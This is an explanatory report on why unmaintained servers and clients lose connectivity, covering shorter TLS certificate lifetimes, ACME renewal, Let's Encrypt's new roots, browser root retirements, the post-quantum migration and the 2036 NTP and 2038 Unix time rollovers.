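Connected devices can lose access to updates in a simpler way. Some store a copy of their server's certificate, or of the root certificate above it, and trust nothing else. If the operator switches to a certificate that doesn't match, the device rejects the connection it needs to receive a new copy, and its owner usually can't install one.

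Operators sometimes keep an old server running for this reason, or because old devices can't work with a newer one. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 337,000 back ends, the servers that connected devices report to. The researchers could identify the software version on about 23,000 servers that used MQTT, a messaging protocol for such devices, and 10,627 of these ran a version more than five years old. Poor maintenance probably explains many of them, but Tagliaro and colleagues point out that some devices' software would not work with an updated server.

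Most of the back ends had no certificate that could expire. Only 0.16% of those using MQTT or XMPP, another messaging protocol, used TLS. An expired server certificate can't disconnect a device that connects without encryption, though anybody on the route can read its messages.

Tagliaro and colleagues found a wearable heart and lung monitor that was sending its users' names, locations and breathing rates to a server that anyone could read. After the warning, the developers moved to a new server but left the old one running until the remaining users had updated the app. Users who never update will keep their service for as long as the developers are willing to run the insecure server.

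## 2025 to 2029: shorter certificates and faster replacement of roots

A website needs its own certificate, which has to be replaced before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets the rules for these certificates. In 2012 it allowed them to last 60 months. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Few people will want to renew by hand that often, and a server whose owner has gone will keep a valid certificate only if a program on it renews it.

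### How a server renews its certificate

Most of these programs use ACME. For a website with one domain name, a renewal goes like this:

1. The ACME client, a program on the server, sends the CA an order for a certificate and names the domain. It signs the order with the key of its account at the CA.
2. The CA answers with a challenge that contains a random value. It can skip the challenge if the account passed one for the same domain recently.
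3. The client proves that it controls the domain. Under the HTTP-01 method it puts the value in a file on the website. Under DNS-01 it publishes a matching text record in the domain's DNS entries, and under TLS-ALPN-01 it answers a special TLS handshake at the domain's address.
4. The CA looks for the proof from several places on the internet, because an attacker can sometimes divert the traffic in one of them.
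5. The client sends the public half of a key pair, normally a new one, and the CA signs a certificate for it.
6. The client downloads the certificate and the intermediates that the server must send with it.
7. The client installs the files and gets the web server to load them.

This can take seconds, with nobody present, as long as the client's surroundings haven't changed. HTTP-01 fails if somebody has closed the server's port for plain HTTP. DNS-01 fails if the client's password for the DNS provider has stopped working. No method works once the domain's registration has lapsed.

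Proving control of a domain is the hardest part to automate for many users, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. Let's Encrypt has been working on another method, DNS-PERSIST-01, which it expected to offer in 2026. The domain owner publishes one DNS record that stays the same for every renewal, so the client never needs access to the DNS provider. That would suit an unattended server well, but somebody has to set it up first.

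### The industry limits

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) sets the current schedule. The dates below are from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The last column shows how long a CA may rely on an earlier domain check before repeating it.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
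| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The ballot passed in April 2025. Twenty-five CAs and all four participating browser makers voted for it, five CAs abstained, and none opposed it. Ristić (2025) recalls in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* that Apple, which proposed the ballot, had also forced through the 398-day limit in 2020 after the CAs refused to accept one voluntarily. He explains the 47-day figure as a monthly renewal plus some extra time to sort out problems.

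The ballot gives several reasons for shorter lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the domain may since have changed hands. CAs sometimes issue certificates by mistake. They can revoke a bad certificate, but browsers do not learn of revocations as reliably as they enforce expiry dates. Shorter lifetimes would also let the web replace a weak algorithm sooner. The ballot acknowledges that nobody could work out every effect in advance, which is why the limits fall in stages.

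Ristić worried about the state of the tools, because ACME support was poor in 2025 and most web servers did not have it built in. He expected that some old equipment would need a newer machine in front of it to handle the certificates, and that some companies would rather run a private CA than automate. From 15 March 2027, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA that Chrome trusts to offer automatic renewal for each type of website certificate it issues.

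If a server has no automated renewal, the limit on certificate lifetime is also the longest its certificate can stay valid after the owner stops maintaining it. A website abandoned just after its owner installed a 398-day certificate on 14 March 2026 would work until April 2027. From March 2029, a new certificate on an abandoned website will expire within 47 days.

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes ahead of the industry's schedule. It still issues 90-day certificates by default and offers six-day ones on request. Since 13 May 2026, users have been able to opt in to 45-day certificates. The default will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028. Let's Encrypt says that shorter lifetimes limit the damage when somebody steals a key and make revocation more efficient. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose 90 days in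 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people who renewed by hand. Automation has since become much more common.

Let's Encrypt will also shorten the time it can reuse a domain check, from 30 days to 10 and then to seven hours. This should matter little to a server that renews every 60 days, because it already needs a new check each time.

### A script that renews every 60 days

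Many people set up renewal years ago as a job that runs at a fixed interval. Sixty days was a sensible interval for a 90-day certificate. Suppose the job runs every 60 days and does not retry a failed renewal until the next run.

| Certificate lifetime | Normal renewal on day 60 | If one renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days to spare | Expired for 30 days |
| 64 days | 4 days to spare | Expired for 56 days |
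| 45 days | 15 days too late | Expired for 75 days |

If such a job runs on 1 January 2027, its later runs fall on 2 March 2027 and every 60 days after that. From March 2027 it receives 64-day certificates, and the website keeps working. On 25 February 2028 it receives its first 45-day certificate, which expires on 10 April. The next run is on 25 April, so visitors see a certificate error for 15 days. The website then recovers without anybody touching it, works for 45 days and fails again for 15. On every server with this kind of job, the first gap will start between about 1 April and 30 May 2028, depending on the day the job runs.

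A client that renews when 30 days remain does not have this problem. It renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days, a 64-day certificate after 34 and a 45-day certificate after 15. It renews 45-day certificates four times as often as 90-day ones, but always with 30 days left. The rule is unsuitable only for six-day certificates, which never have 30 days left, so the client would try to renew every time it ran.

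Since version 4.0, Certbot, a widely used ACME client from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has renewed certificates when a third of their lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under ten days (EFF, 2025). For a 45-day certificate, that leaves 15 days to complete the renewal. A client that tries every day will get through a week-long outage at the CA or the DNS provider, but a three-week outage, which a 90-day certificate would have survived, now takes the website down.

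A client can also get renewal dates from the CA through an extension called ACME Renewal Information (ARI). According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, this lets the CA spread out renewals or bring them forward in an emergency. A server with ARI needs no change in 2027 or 2028, because the CA supplies the new dates.

### Expired certificates on servers left alone

A server keeps answering after its certificate expires. Jose, Saidi and Gasser (2023) found many servers with expired certificates in *Analyzing IoT Hosts in the IPv6 Internet*. In June 2022 they scanned 530 million internet addresses for machines that use the messaging protocols of connected devices, and 2,239 of these machines presented a certificate.

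| Protocol | Machines with a certificate | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| AMQP | 128 | 25.0% |
| MQTT | 858 | 23.7% |
| XMPP | 1,253 | 13.0% |

Together that is about 18%. Most of the expired certificates had been out of date for more than 100 days, and some for more than three years. Let's Encrypt had issued more of the expired MQTT certificates than any other CA. Its certificates are made for automatic renewal, so on many of these machines the automation had probably broken, or nobody had set it up.

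Many of the machines were probably servers that devices report to, not the devices themselves, since they sat in hosting companies' networks. AMQP and XMPP also have other uses. The figures describe only a small part of the internet, because the scan covered only the newer IPv6 addresses, where such machines are rare. They still suggest that the operators either had clients that failed open or had no clients left.

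### Let's Encrypt's new roots

A website can also break after a successful renewal if the new certificate comes from an issuer that the server's software doesn't expect. Let's Encrypt made this possible when it changed its roots.

On 3 September 2025 it generated two new ones, Root YR and Root YE. YR uses RSA and YE uses elliptic curves, the two kinds of key that web certificates commonly have. They are to replace ISRG Root X1 and ISRG Root X2, and Let's Encrypt cross-signed them with the older pair. No major trust store contained the new roots in August 2026, so for now clients accept them only through the cross-signs. The default chains are therefore longer than before:

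- RSA: website → YR1 or YR2 → Root YR (cross-signed) → ISRG Root X1
- Elliptic curve: website → YE1 or YE2 → Root YE (cross-signed) → ISRG Root X2 (cross-signed) → ISRG Root X1

The server has to send every certificate between its own and X1. In *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, Gable (2025) accepted the extra data because the same chain has to work for clients that don't yet know the new roots and for clients that will drop the old roots as soon as the new ones arrive.

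Let's Encrypt had planned to make these chains the default on 13 May 2026, but on 8 May it temporarily stopped issuing certificates. According to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the cross-signs lacked a field stating what a certificate is for, which the browser makers' shared rules had required since June 2025. Let's Encrypt revoked the faulty cross-signs and made new ones. Websites' own certificates remained valid, but those from the new hierarchy needed the new cross-sign in their chain. Let's Encrypt advised their owners to renew and signalled ARI clients to do so immediately. The new chains became the default on 27 May.

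The halt would hardly have affected a client that tries to renew every day. A job that runs every 60 days and happened to run during the halt would have failed, leaving the website with an expired certificate for a month.

The change of chains caused more visible trouble. In *Today (re)issued Certificates from Issuer YR2 have a Revoked Cert in Chain*, Frank's program fetched certificates centrally and passed them on to several web servers. It received a complete chain but seems to have saved only the first of two intermediates. In *Certbot fullchain missing intermediates*, the suspected cause was an in-house ACME server that passed certificates on to other machines. *Heads up for anyone using Let's Encrypt with Caddy* describes a website whose owner had set the Caddy web server to prefer the smallest chain. After the switch, Firefox rejected the site's new certificate until the owner removed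 the setting. The smallest chain ends at Root YE, which would explain the error. According to *New LE YE1 CAs not trusted, causing PBS connection to be lost*, a backup system lost its connection because it did not trust YE1.

These are individual forum posts, and Let's Encrypt itself was sending the right chain. One reply to Frank suggested that certain software had rarely had to handle chains of more than one intermediate. A browser may hide the fault from the website's owner. In *Chain validation issues with YE/YR under Linux distributions*, Firefox opened test websites that sent an incomplete chain, while curl on several versions of Linux refused them.

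Software that stored an old intermediate fails for a related reason. A server that always sends the same saved intermediate will send the wrong one when its certificate comes from a different issuer, much as some servers sent the expired R3 in 2021. A client that accepts only one particular intermediate will reject the new ones. Let's Encrypt's older intermediates don't expire until 12 March 2027, but that gives little protection because Let's Encrypt stopped using them by default on 27 May 2026. The last 90-day certificate from before the switch had expired by 25 August. Let's Encrypt now picks one of its current intermediates at random for each certificate, to discourage people from relying on any one of them (Gable, 2025, *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*).

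### The end of certificates for logging in

Some programs also use a website certificate instead of a password to identify themselves when they connect to someone else's server. Until 2026 Let's Encrypt certificates allowed this, because each listed both server authentication and client authentication as purposes. Chrome's rules now require CAs to separate the two. *Ending TLS Client Authentication Certificate Support in 2026* (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop including client authentication, since a private CA serves many of these uses better.

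Let's Encrypt first removed the purpose from its default certificates. Those who needed more time could request a separate type of certificate, called a profile, but after 13 May 2026 only accounts that had already used this profile could do so. Let's Encrypt withdrew the profile on 8 July, and the last 90-day certificates issued under it expired by 6 October 2026.

For an unattended program that used the default type, the failure is easy to misread because the renewal succeeds, the certificate is valid and the website opens normally, but the other server refuses the login. If a server is set to require the withdrawn profile, its renewals fail and its website goes down along with the login. In Certbot, this happens if the owner marked the profile as required, but not if they marked it as preferred.

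Other CAs have to follow. Chrome's policy allows new website certificates to carry only the server purpose from 15 March 2027.

### Browser makers retire roots early

Mozilla and Google now remove a root certificate's trust for websites when its key is 15 years old, so its end date is no longer a fair guide to how long it will be useful. They are removing trust from older roots in yearly batches.

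| Key created | Trust for websites ends |
|---|---|
| Before 2006 | 15 April 2025 |
| 2006 to 2007 | 15 April 2026 |
| 2008 to 2009 | 15 April 2027 |
| 2010 to 2011 | 15 April 2028 |
| 2012 to 14 April 2014 | 15 April 2029 |
| Later | 15 years after creation |

Google treats these dates as approximate and may keep a root longer if its CA has applied in good time to replace it. It first proposed a limit of seven years and settled on 15 after hearing from the CAs. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* explains that old roots were exempt from later rules, and that CAs need practice in replacing roots in case somebody finds a weakness in the cryptography. Fourteen roots lost Mozilla's trust for websites in 2026, and nineteen more will lose it in April 2027.

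Chrome's policy can end a root sooner than that. It asks CAs to apply for a replacement within five years of Chrome adding a root. Once Chrome starts distributing the replacement, the CA has 90 days to switch, and Chrome rejects any certificate issued from the old root after that. From 15 September 2027, each CA may normally have only two roots. Roots that also serve purposes other than websites must be removed too. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, has accepted that Chrome will not trust certificates issued under one of its hierarchies after 30 September 2026.

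For most of the main roots, the printed expiry is now years later than the date on which browsers stop trusting them.

| Root | Printed expiry | Browser trust for websites ends |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert Global Root CA | 2031 | Ended in 2026 |
| GlobalSign Root CA – R3 | 2029 | April 2027 |
| Go Daddy Root – G2 | 2037 | April 2027 |
| USERTrust RSA (Sectigo) | 2038 | April 2027 |
| DigiCert Global Root G2 | 2038 | April 2029 |
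| Amazon Root CA 1 | 2038 | 2030 |
| ISRG Root X1 (Let's Encrypt) | 2035 | June 2030 |
| GTS Root R1 (Google) | 2036 | 2031 |
| ISRG Root X2 (Let's Encrypt) | 2040 | September 2035 |
| Root YR and Root YE (Let's Encrypt) | 2045 | Not yet trusted directly |

### What this does to a frozen trust store

A machine whose trust store never changes keeps accepting the old roots. It loses access to websites when their CAs start issuing from newer roots that it never received, which the CAs do because the sites have to work in current browsers. Mozilla expects a new root to take two to three years to get into the main trust stores and then to be used for about ten years. A root that might once have served for 20 or 25 years will now serve for about half as long.

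Cross-signs reduce this problem. Chrome requires a CA to cross-sign its new root with the old one before applying to have the new root included, so that copies of Chrome that can't update their list of roots will still accept certificates issued under the new root. But a cross-sign works only until it expires, and only while servers send it.

A container image built in December 2026 and never rebuilt almost certainly contains X1 and X2, and may well lack YR and YE. It can open websites that use Let's Encrypt as long as they send the long chain. The YR cross-sign from X1 runs until 2 September 2032, but it may stop being useful sooner. Let's Encrypt's *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony* (2025) describes a plan to create another generation of roots in 2030 and then make chains to the Y roots the default, with the X roots still available to website operators who ask for them. Few operators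 are likely to ask, because few will know of a visitor that needs them.

If Let's Encrypt keeps to that plan, the image will start to lose access to websites in about 2030, as each site renews its certificate, regardless of X1's 2035 expiry date. An image that already had the Y roots would last longer, so two machines set up a few months apart could fail years apart.

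## 2026 to 2035: the withdrawal of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography

Let's Encrypt's new roots use RSA and elliptic curves, like nearly every other website certificate. Both methods depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a machine, but governments and technology companies have spent years preparing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. In December 2026 several of them brought their plans forward because AI models had found weaknesses in some of the internet's current cryptography. An old program will lose access to a server once the server stops accepting the methods the program supports.

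### Two jobs in the handshake

TLS needs public-key cryptography so that the client and server can agree on a secret key while others may be listening, and so that the server can prove its identity with a signature. Elliptic curves can do both. TLS 1.3 uses RSA only for signatures, though older versions could also use it to send keys.

ML-KEM replaces the old methods of agreeing a key, and ML-DSA replaces the old signatures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published both as standards in August 2024. Software on the web usually combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve called X25519, so that an attacker has to break both. The combination, X25519MLKEM768, works like this:

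1. The client makes two temporary key pairs, one for ML-KEM and one for X25519, and sends both public keys in its ClientHello.
2. The server uses the ML-KEM public key to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy of it. It sends back the encrypted copy, along with an X25519 public key of its own.
3. The client decrypts the secret with its ML-KEM private key, and each side calculates the X25519 secret.
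4. Both sides derive the connection's keys from the two secrets together.

The industry began by replacing key agreement because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later. Replacing signatures seemed less urgent because nobody can impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended. In April 2026, however, Cloudflare (2026) made signatures its priority. Google had just announced a much faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves, and Oratomic had estimated that a quantum computer with 10,000 qubits could break P-256, one of the most common curves.

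Signatures are also harder to replace. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and a handshake carries several signatures. Browser makers therefore plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates. A CA gathers many websites' certificates into one structure, signs only the hash at the top and gives each website a short proof that its certificate is included. A browser that has already downloaded the signed hash needs only the proof, but software that gets no updates would not have the hash.

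### Why TLS 1.2 will not get the new algorithms

Engineers could have added ML-KEM to TLS 1.2, and some built experimental versions with other post-quantum methods, but the IETF has ruled out post-quantum cryptography for that version. It has also frozen TLS 1.2, so it will approve urgent security fixes but almost no other changes. The freeze doesn't require anybody to turn TLS 1.2 off, and RFC 8996, which forbade TLS 1.0 and 1.1, doesn't apply to TLS 1.2.

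A client that supports TLS 1.3 but not ML-KEM needs a newer library to use the new key exchange. A client that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 also needs TLS 1.3.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for the country's military and intelligence systems, has gone further than the IETF. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an NSA advisory of 2 December told operators of those systems to move their TLS services to version 1.3. *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026), which links to an iTnews report, quotes the advisory as saying that this upgrade "often delivers immediate risk reduction". The advisory does not bind ordinary website operators, though many will read it as a sign of future rules.

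### Adding an algorithm and refusing one

An old client can still connect to a server after ML-KEM is added, because the two still have an elliptic curve in common. The client fails only when the operator removes the old methods from the server's list.

Similarly, a server can keep two certificates, one with a conventional signature and one with a post-quantum signature, and choose between them based on the signature types the client lists. This works as long as some CA still issues the conventional certificate and the operator installs it.

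However, adding new algorithms while still accepting the old ones does not give full protection. If somebody learns to forge elliptic-curve signatures, an up-to-date browser that still accepts such signatures from some websites could accept a forged one for any website, including those that have upgraded. Cloudflare explains that the complete remedy for this downgrade attack is to disable the old algorithms, but it considered this infeasible on the web because servers have to keep serving clients that lack the new certificates. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* also reports that conventional cryptography would stay active for HTTPS.

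Cloudflare proposed a way to protect new clients without refusing old ones. A website could instruct browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it on later visits, much as websites now instruct browsers to use only encrypted connections. Old clients would ignore the instruction and connect as before. Public certificate logs could also help expose forged certificates.

If an old client uses a weak method of key agreement, an eavesdropper can read only that client's traffic, so an operator can tolerate it. With signatures, however, Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that a forgeable root exposes every client that trusts it, including those that already trust its replacement. Maintained clients will therefore have to drop the old roots eventually. CAs will then have little reason to keep issuing conventional certificates, and clients that accept no other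 kind will lose access to websites one at a time as each certificate comes up for renewal.

### Government deadlines

NIST's report IR 8547 sets out when the US government will stop approving the old algorithms. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. The 2024 draft had applied that date only to weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA. An organisation may still use a deprecated algorithm if it accepts the risk, but may not use a disallowed one to protect new data. According to Cloudflare, NIST planned to disallow RSA and elliptic curves completely in 2035.

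Those dates apply to federal agencies and their suppliers. A private website could keep using RSA after 2035 without breaking any NIST rule, although products built for government customers tend to reach other users too.

An executive order in 2026 moved the mandatory federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto. The White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk "as feasible" by 31 December 2030, which leaves room for old systems that nobody can upgrade. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms. The NSA's rules also set dates by which products must use only those algorithms, such as 2030 for VPN products. A client that supports only RSA and elliptic curves can't connect to a system that follows such a rule.

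Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. According to Hurst, the centre answered the NSA's warning by pointing to this existing timetable, and still advises most users to take a measured approach.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said in a press release, partly reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move in Anthropic's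 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but gave no dates.

None of the agencies named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tries to infer them from the advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for. He notes that the list includes P-256 and the signature method Ed25519 but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, and concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), from the security consultancy Latacora, reaches the same conclusion.

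Hurst is less sure. He points out that P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits were already NSA policy before this advisory, so their inclusion doesn't necessarily mean anyone has found a new attack. He thinks the published text isn't enough to tell whether he or Valsorda is right. This matters for old software because operators could fall back on other conventional methods if only 256-bit curves were weak.

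Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, reports that the security technologist Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers call any system "broken" if it is weaker than its design, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice. The cryptographer Adam Back replied that the NSA's approved list had excluded P-256 since 2015. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, first told people to assume that the problem affected anything with RSA or elliptic curves. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, he then softened this to "follow the NSA guidelines".

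On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving up the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and will finish critical systems earlier.

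The companies did not name an algorithm or estimate the resources an attack would need, and they are withholding their methods. They did not say how the migration will affect older clients. "Our own systems" could mean internal networks, the servers that customers' programs call, or both. Under the statement, either company could finish on time by adding ML-KEM everywhere and still accept clients that lack it, or it could refuse them.

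### The dates announced so far

The last column of the table below shows how each step would affect a client that supports TLS 1.3, RSA and elliptic curves but no post-quantum algorithm.

| Date | Step | Effect on the old client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US national security equipment must support post-quantum algorithms | None by itself |
| Early 2027 | First post-quantum website certificates | None while websites keep a conventional one |
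| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting CAs' P-256 keys | Small, because websites can switch to RSA or P-384 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI migrate their systems | Not announced |
| End of 2027 | Cloudflare completes its migration | None under its plan of April 2026 |
| 2030 | VPN products in US national security systems use only post-quantum algorithms | Can't connect to them |
| 31 December 2030 | US agencies have removed as much quantum risk as feasible | May lose some government servers |
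| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves | No automatic effect |
| 2035 | NIST's earlier date for disallowing both | Loses servers that follow the rule |

On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought its own date forward from 2029 because AI-accelerated research had made the move more urgent. Its new certificate authority was already due to issue post-quantum certificates from early 2027. According to Zorz (2026), it has applied to four of the programmes that decide which root certificates to trust. GeekRadar (2026) gives the end of March as the target for being ready.

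No large public service seems to have set a date yet for refusing clients that lack ML-KEM. The closest equivalent is in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), but there the browser refuses websites. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any website whose certificate chain includes a CA key that uses P-256. Google didn't explain why it chose that curve. Martin suggests that it may have followed the NSA, since the replacements Google recommended meet an older NSA standard that never allowed P-256.

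This date may affect an unattended website before it affects any unattended client. If the website's owner installs a 200-day certificate with an affected chain on 5 December 2026, the certificate will be valid until June 2027, but visitors with Chrome will see the warning from mid-March. A website that renews automatically every 60 days will replace its certificate in time if its CA switches to a different key by about 14 January.

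Chrome's rule currently applies only to CAs' keys, though Google has urged website operators to stop using P-256 for their own keys too. Extending the rule to website keys could affect many abandoned servers, because Certbot creates P-256 keys by default. Certbot would keep renewing their certificates, but Chrome would reject the keys in them.

### Where a program frozen in 2026 stands

Support for the new key exchange arrived in common software within about two years.

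| Software | First version with X25519MLKEM768 on by default | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 132 | October 2024 |
| Chrome | 131 | November 2024 |
| Go, a programming language with its own TLS library | 1.24 | February 2025 |
| OpenSSL | 3.5 | April 2025 |
| Java | 27 | September 2026 |

Two copies of the same Python agent, installed in the same year, can differ in whether they support post-quantum cryptography if their servers run different versions of Linux. Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 12, two widely used versions, come with OpenSSL 3.0 and keep it for years, adding security fixes but few new features. Debian 13 comes with OpenSSL 3.5, which supports post-quantum algorithms.

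A program that supports post-quantum key exchange could still agree on keys with a server that refuses elliptic curves, but it probably could not verify a Merkle Tree Certificate, because browsers and CAs were still testing these together in December 2026. OpenSSL 3.5 can check ordinary ML-DSA signatures, but that is of little use on the web if CAs issue post-quantum certificates only in the new form. Almost all software frozen in 2026 will therefore depend on websites continuing to offer conventional certificates.

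Use of the new key exchange has grown quickly. Cloudflare found it in 45% of human traffic to its network in an early report, more than 65% in April 2026 and 73% by December. Latacora cites a separate measurement in which about six in ten responding websites among the 10,000 most popular negotiated it. Cloudflare's figures exclude automated traffic, such as an agent calling a service from a server, so the share among such programs could be quite different.

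### How soon servers might refuse old clients

The large services stopped accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 between 9½ and 18 years after a replacement appeared. If they took as long after NIST's publication of ML-KEM, they would stop accepting RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange between 2034 and 2042. On the same assumption, they would stop accepting TLS 1.2, whose successor, TLS 1.3, appeared in 2018, between 2028 and 2036.

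Hurst cites a similar precedent in which the US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to sign their domain names with DNSSEC. The agencies had guidance and a pilot project, but nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without signatures. In April Cloudflare expected the move to post-quantum signatures to take "years, not months", because each system depends on others that somebody else has to upgrade.

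Operators also consider how many customers they would lose. Almost all of AWS's customers had moved to newer versions before AWS dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1, whereas about 27% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare still lacks ML-KEM. That share fell by about eight percentage points in the eight months to December. At that pace it would reach zero in early 2029, but the last few per cent usually take much longer.

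The case for an earlier refusal depends on the weaknesses found in 2026. TLS 1.0 stayed in service so long partly because its faults were hard to exploit. If an attack on 256-bit curves became practical, an eavesdropper could read the passwords and access keys that old clients send. The operator of a public website might tolerate that, but a bank would have much more reason to refuse the connection. So would a provider of hosted models, whose customers usually send a secret key with every request.

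When they think they must, companies can also act much faster than they did over TLS 1.0. Google gave websites 102 days' notice of its rule on P-256. For TLS 1.0, GitHub gave a year's notice of its 2018 cut-off, and Microsoft postponed the Azure Storage cut-off until 2026. Valsorda is preparing for attacks on elliptic curves or RSA to improve within weeks or months.

Operators could also take a middle course and refuse only the 256-bit curves. The advisory allows for something like this. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, quotes its advice that systems without post-quantum settings use "the strongest approved classical options". Most TLS libraries of the past decade support P-384, even if they prefer a smaller curve. In TLS 1.3, a server that does not accept the client's first choice can ask it to try again with another curve from its list,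 which adds one more exchange of messages. Most clients would then stay connected, and only those whose makers had left out P-384 would fail.

That makes operators more likely to refuse 256-bit curves early than to refuse every conventional method early. They would lose few customers by refusing 256-bit curves, but refusing every conventional method would still turn away about a quarter of their visitors. A general refusal before 2030 seems unlikely unless somebody shows a practical attack on P-384 or RSA as well. Individual providers, especially those with government customers, could move sooner. AWS removed TLS 1.0 from its endpoints for federal users almost three years before it removed it from the rest.

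The migration can also cut off a program whose cryptography is up to date. Cloudflare advises operators who have disabled the old algorithms to replace every password and access token that passed through the vulnerable system, since an attacker may have recorded them. An unattended program has no one to give it the new token, so it keeps sending the old one, which the server rejects even though the TLS connection works.

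## 2036 to 2038: the NTP and 32-bit Unix time overflows

Operators can delay the withdrawal of RSA for as long as their customers need it, as many did with TLS 1.0, but they can't move the next two dates, which are fixed by the size of the counters that hold the time. On 7 February 2036, the seconds counter overflows in the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks. On 19 January 2038, the same happens in every program that stores Unix time in a signed 32-bit integer. The GPS week number rolls over again ten months later.

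### From 2038 back to 1901

The largest value of a signed 32-bit count is 2,147,483,647. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

2,147,483,647 = 24,855 × 86,400 + 11,647.

A signed 32-bit Unix clock reaches its maximum 24,855 days and 11,647 seconds after the start of 1 January 1970, at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, it falls back 2³² seconds, just over 136 years, to 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901, then continues at normal speed. It will read 1 January 1970 in February 2106.

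On such a clock, no website certificate is valid yet. Waiting would not help, because the earliest start date that a certificate's two-digit year can express is in 1950, which the clock would not reach until February 2086. Renewing the certificate doesn't help either, because the new one starts even later. The security company Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* points out that certificates that appear invalid would cut a device off from most communications even if its own software could cope with the date.

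### The NTP overflow of 2036

An NTP packet gives the time as two 32-bit numbers, the seconds since the start of 1900 and a fraction of a second. The seconds counter is unsigned, so it covers 2³² seconds, a period called an era. Era 0 ends at 06:28:15 UTC on 7 February 2036, and the counter returns to zero a second later. According to *time synchronization and rollovers*, a guide from the German time-server maker Meinberg, packets up to version 4 of the protocol do not carry the era number. The limit is in the packet format, so it applies to 64-bit machines too.

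A client that is already running should hardly notice. It never needs the full date from the server, only the difference between the server's clock and its own. Suppose the client's clock is at 4,294,967,286, ten seconds before the rollover, and the server is already at 5. The subtraction gives

5 − 4,294,967,286 = −4,294,967,281,

and adding 2³² gives 15, so the client is 15 seconds slow. University of Delaware's *NTP Timestamp Calculations* proves that this works across the rollover whenever the client's clock is within 68 years of the right time. In older versions of the software, which do the whole calculation in integers, the margin is only 34 years.

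Starting up is harder, particularly for small devices without a battery-powered clock, because the client has to choose an era before it knows the date. Software makers have chosen different rules:

- NTPsec, a security-focused version of the original NTP software, picks the era that puts the time closest to the date on which somebody compiled the program.
- Chrony, the usual NTP client on many Linux servers, assumes that the time is no more than 50 years before its build date. Lichvar (2014), in *util*, added this rule for systems with 64-bit time. A copy built in 2026 therefore covers 1976 to 2112.
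- Meinberg suggests setting a device without a clock to the release date of its firmware at every start.

If a device's clock starts at 1 January 1970 and it reads an NTP timestamp as the nearest matching time, it still gets the right date after the 2036 rollover, because 1970 is less than 2³¹ seconds before the actual time. From 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January 2038, the nearest match is in 1901, even if the device keeps 64-bit time.

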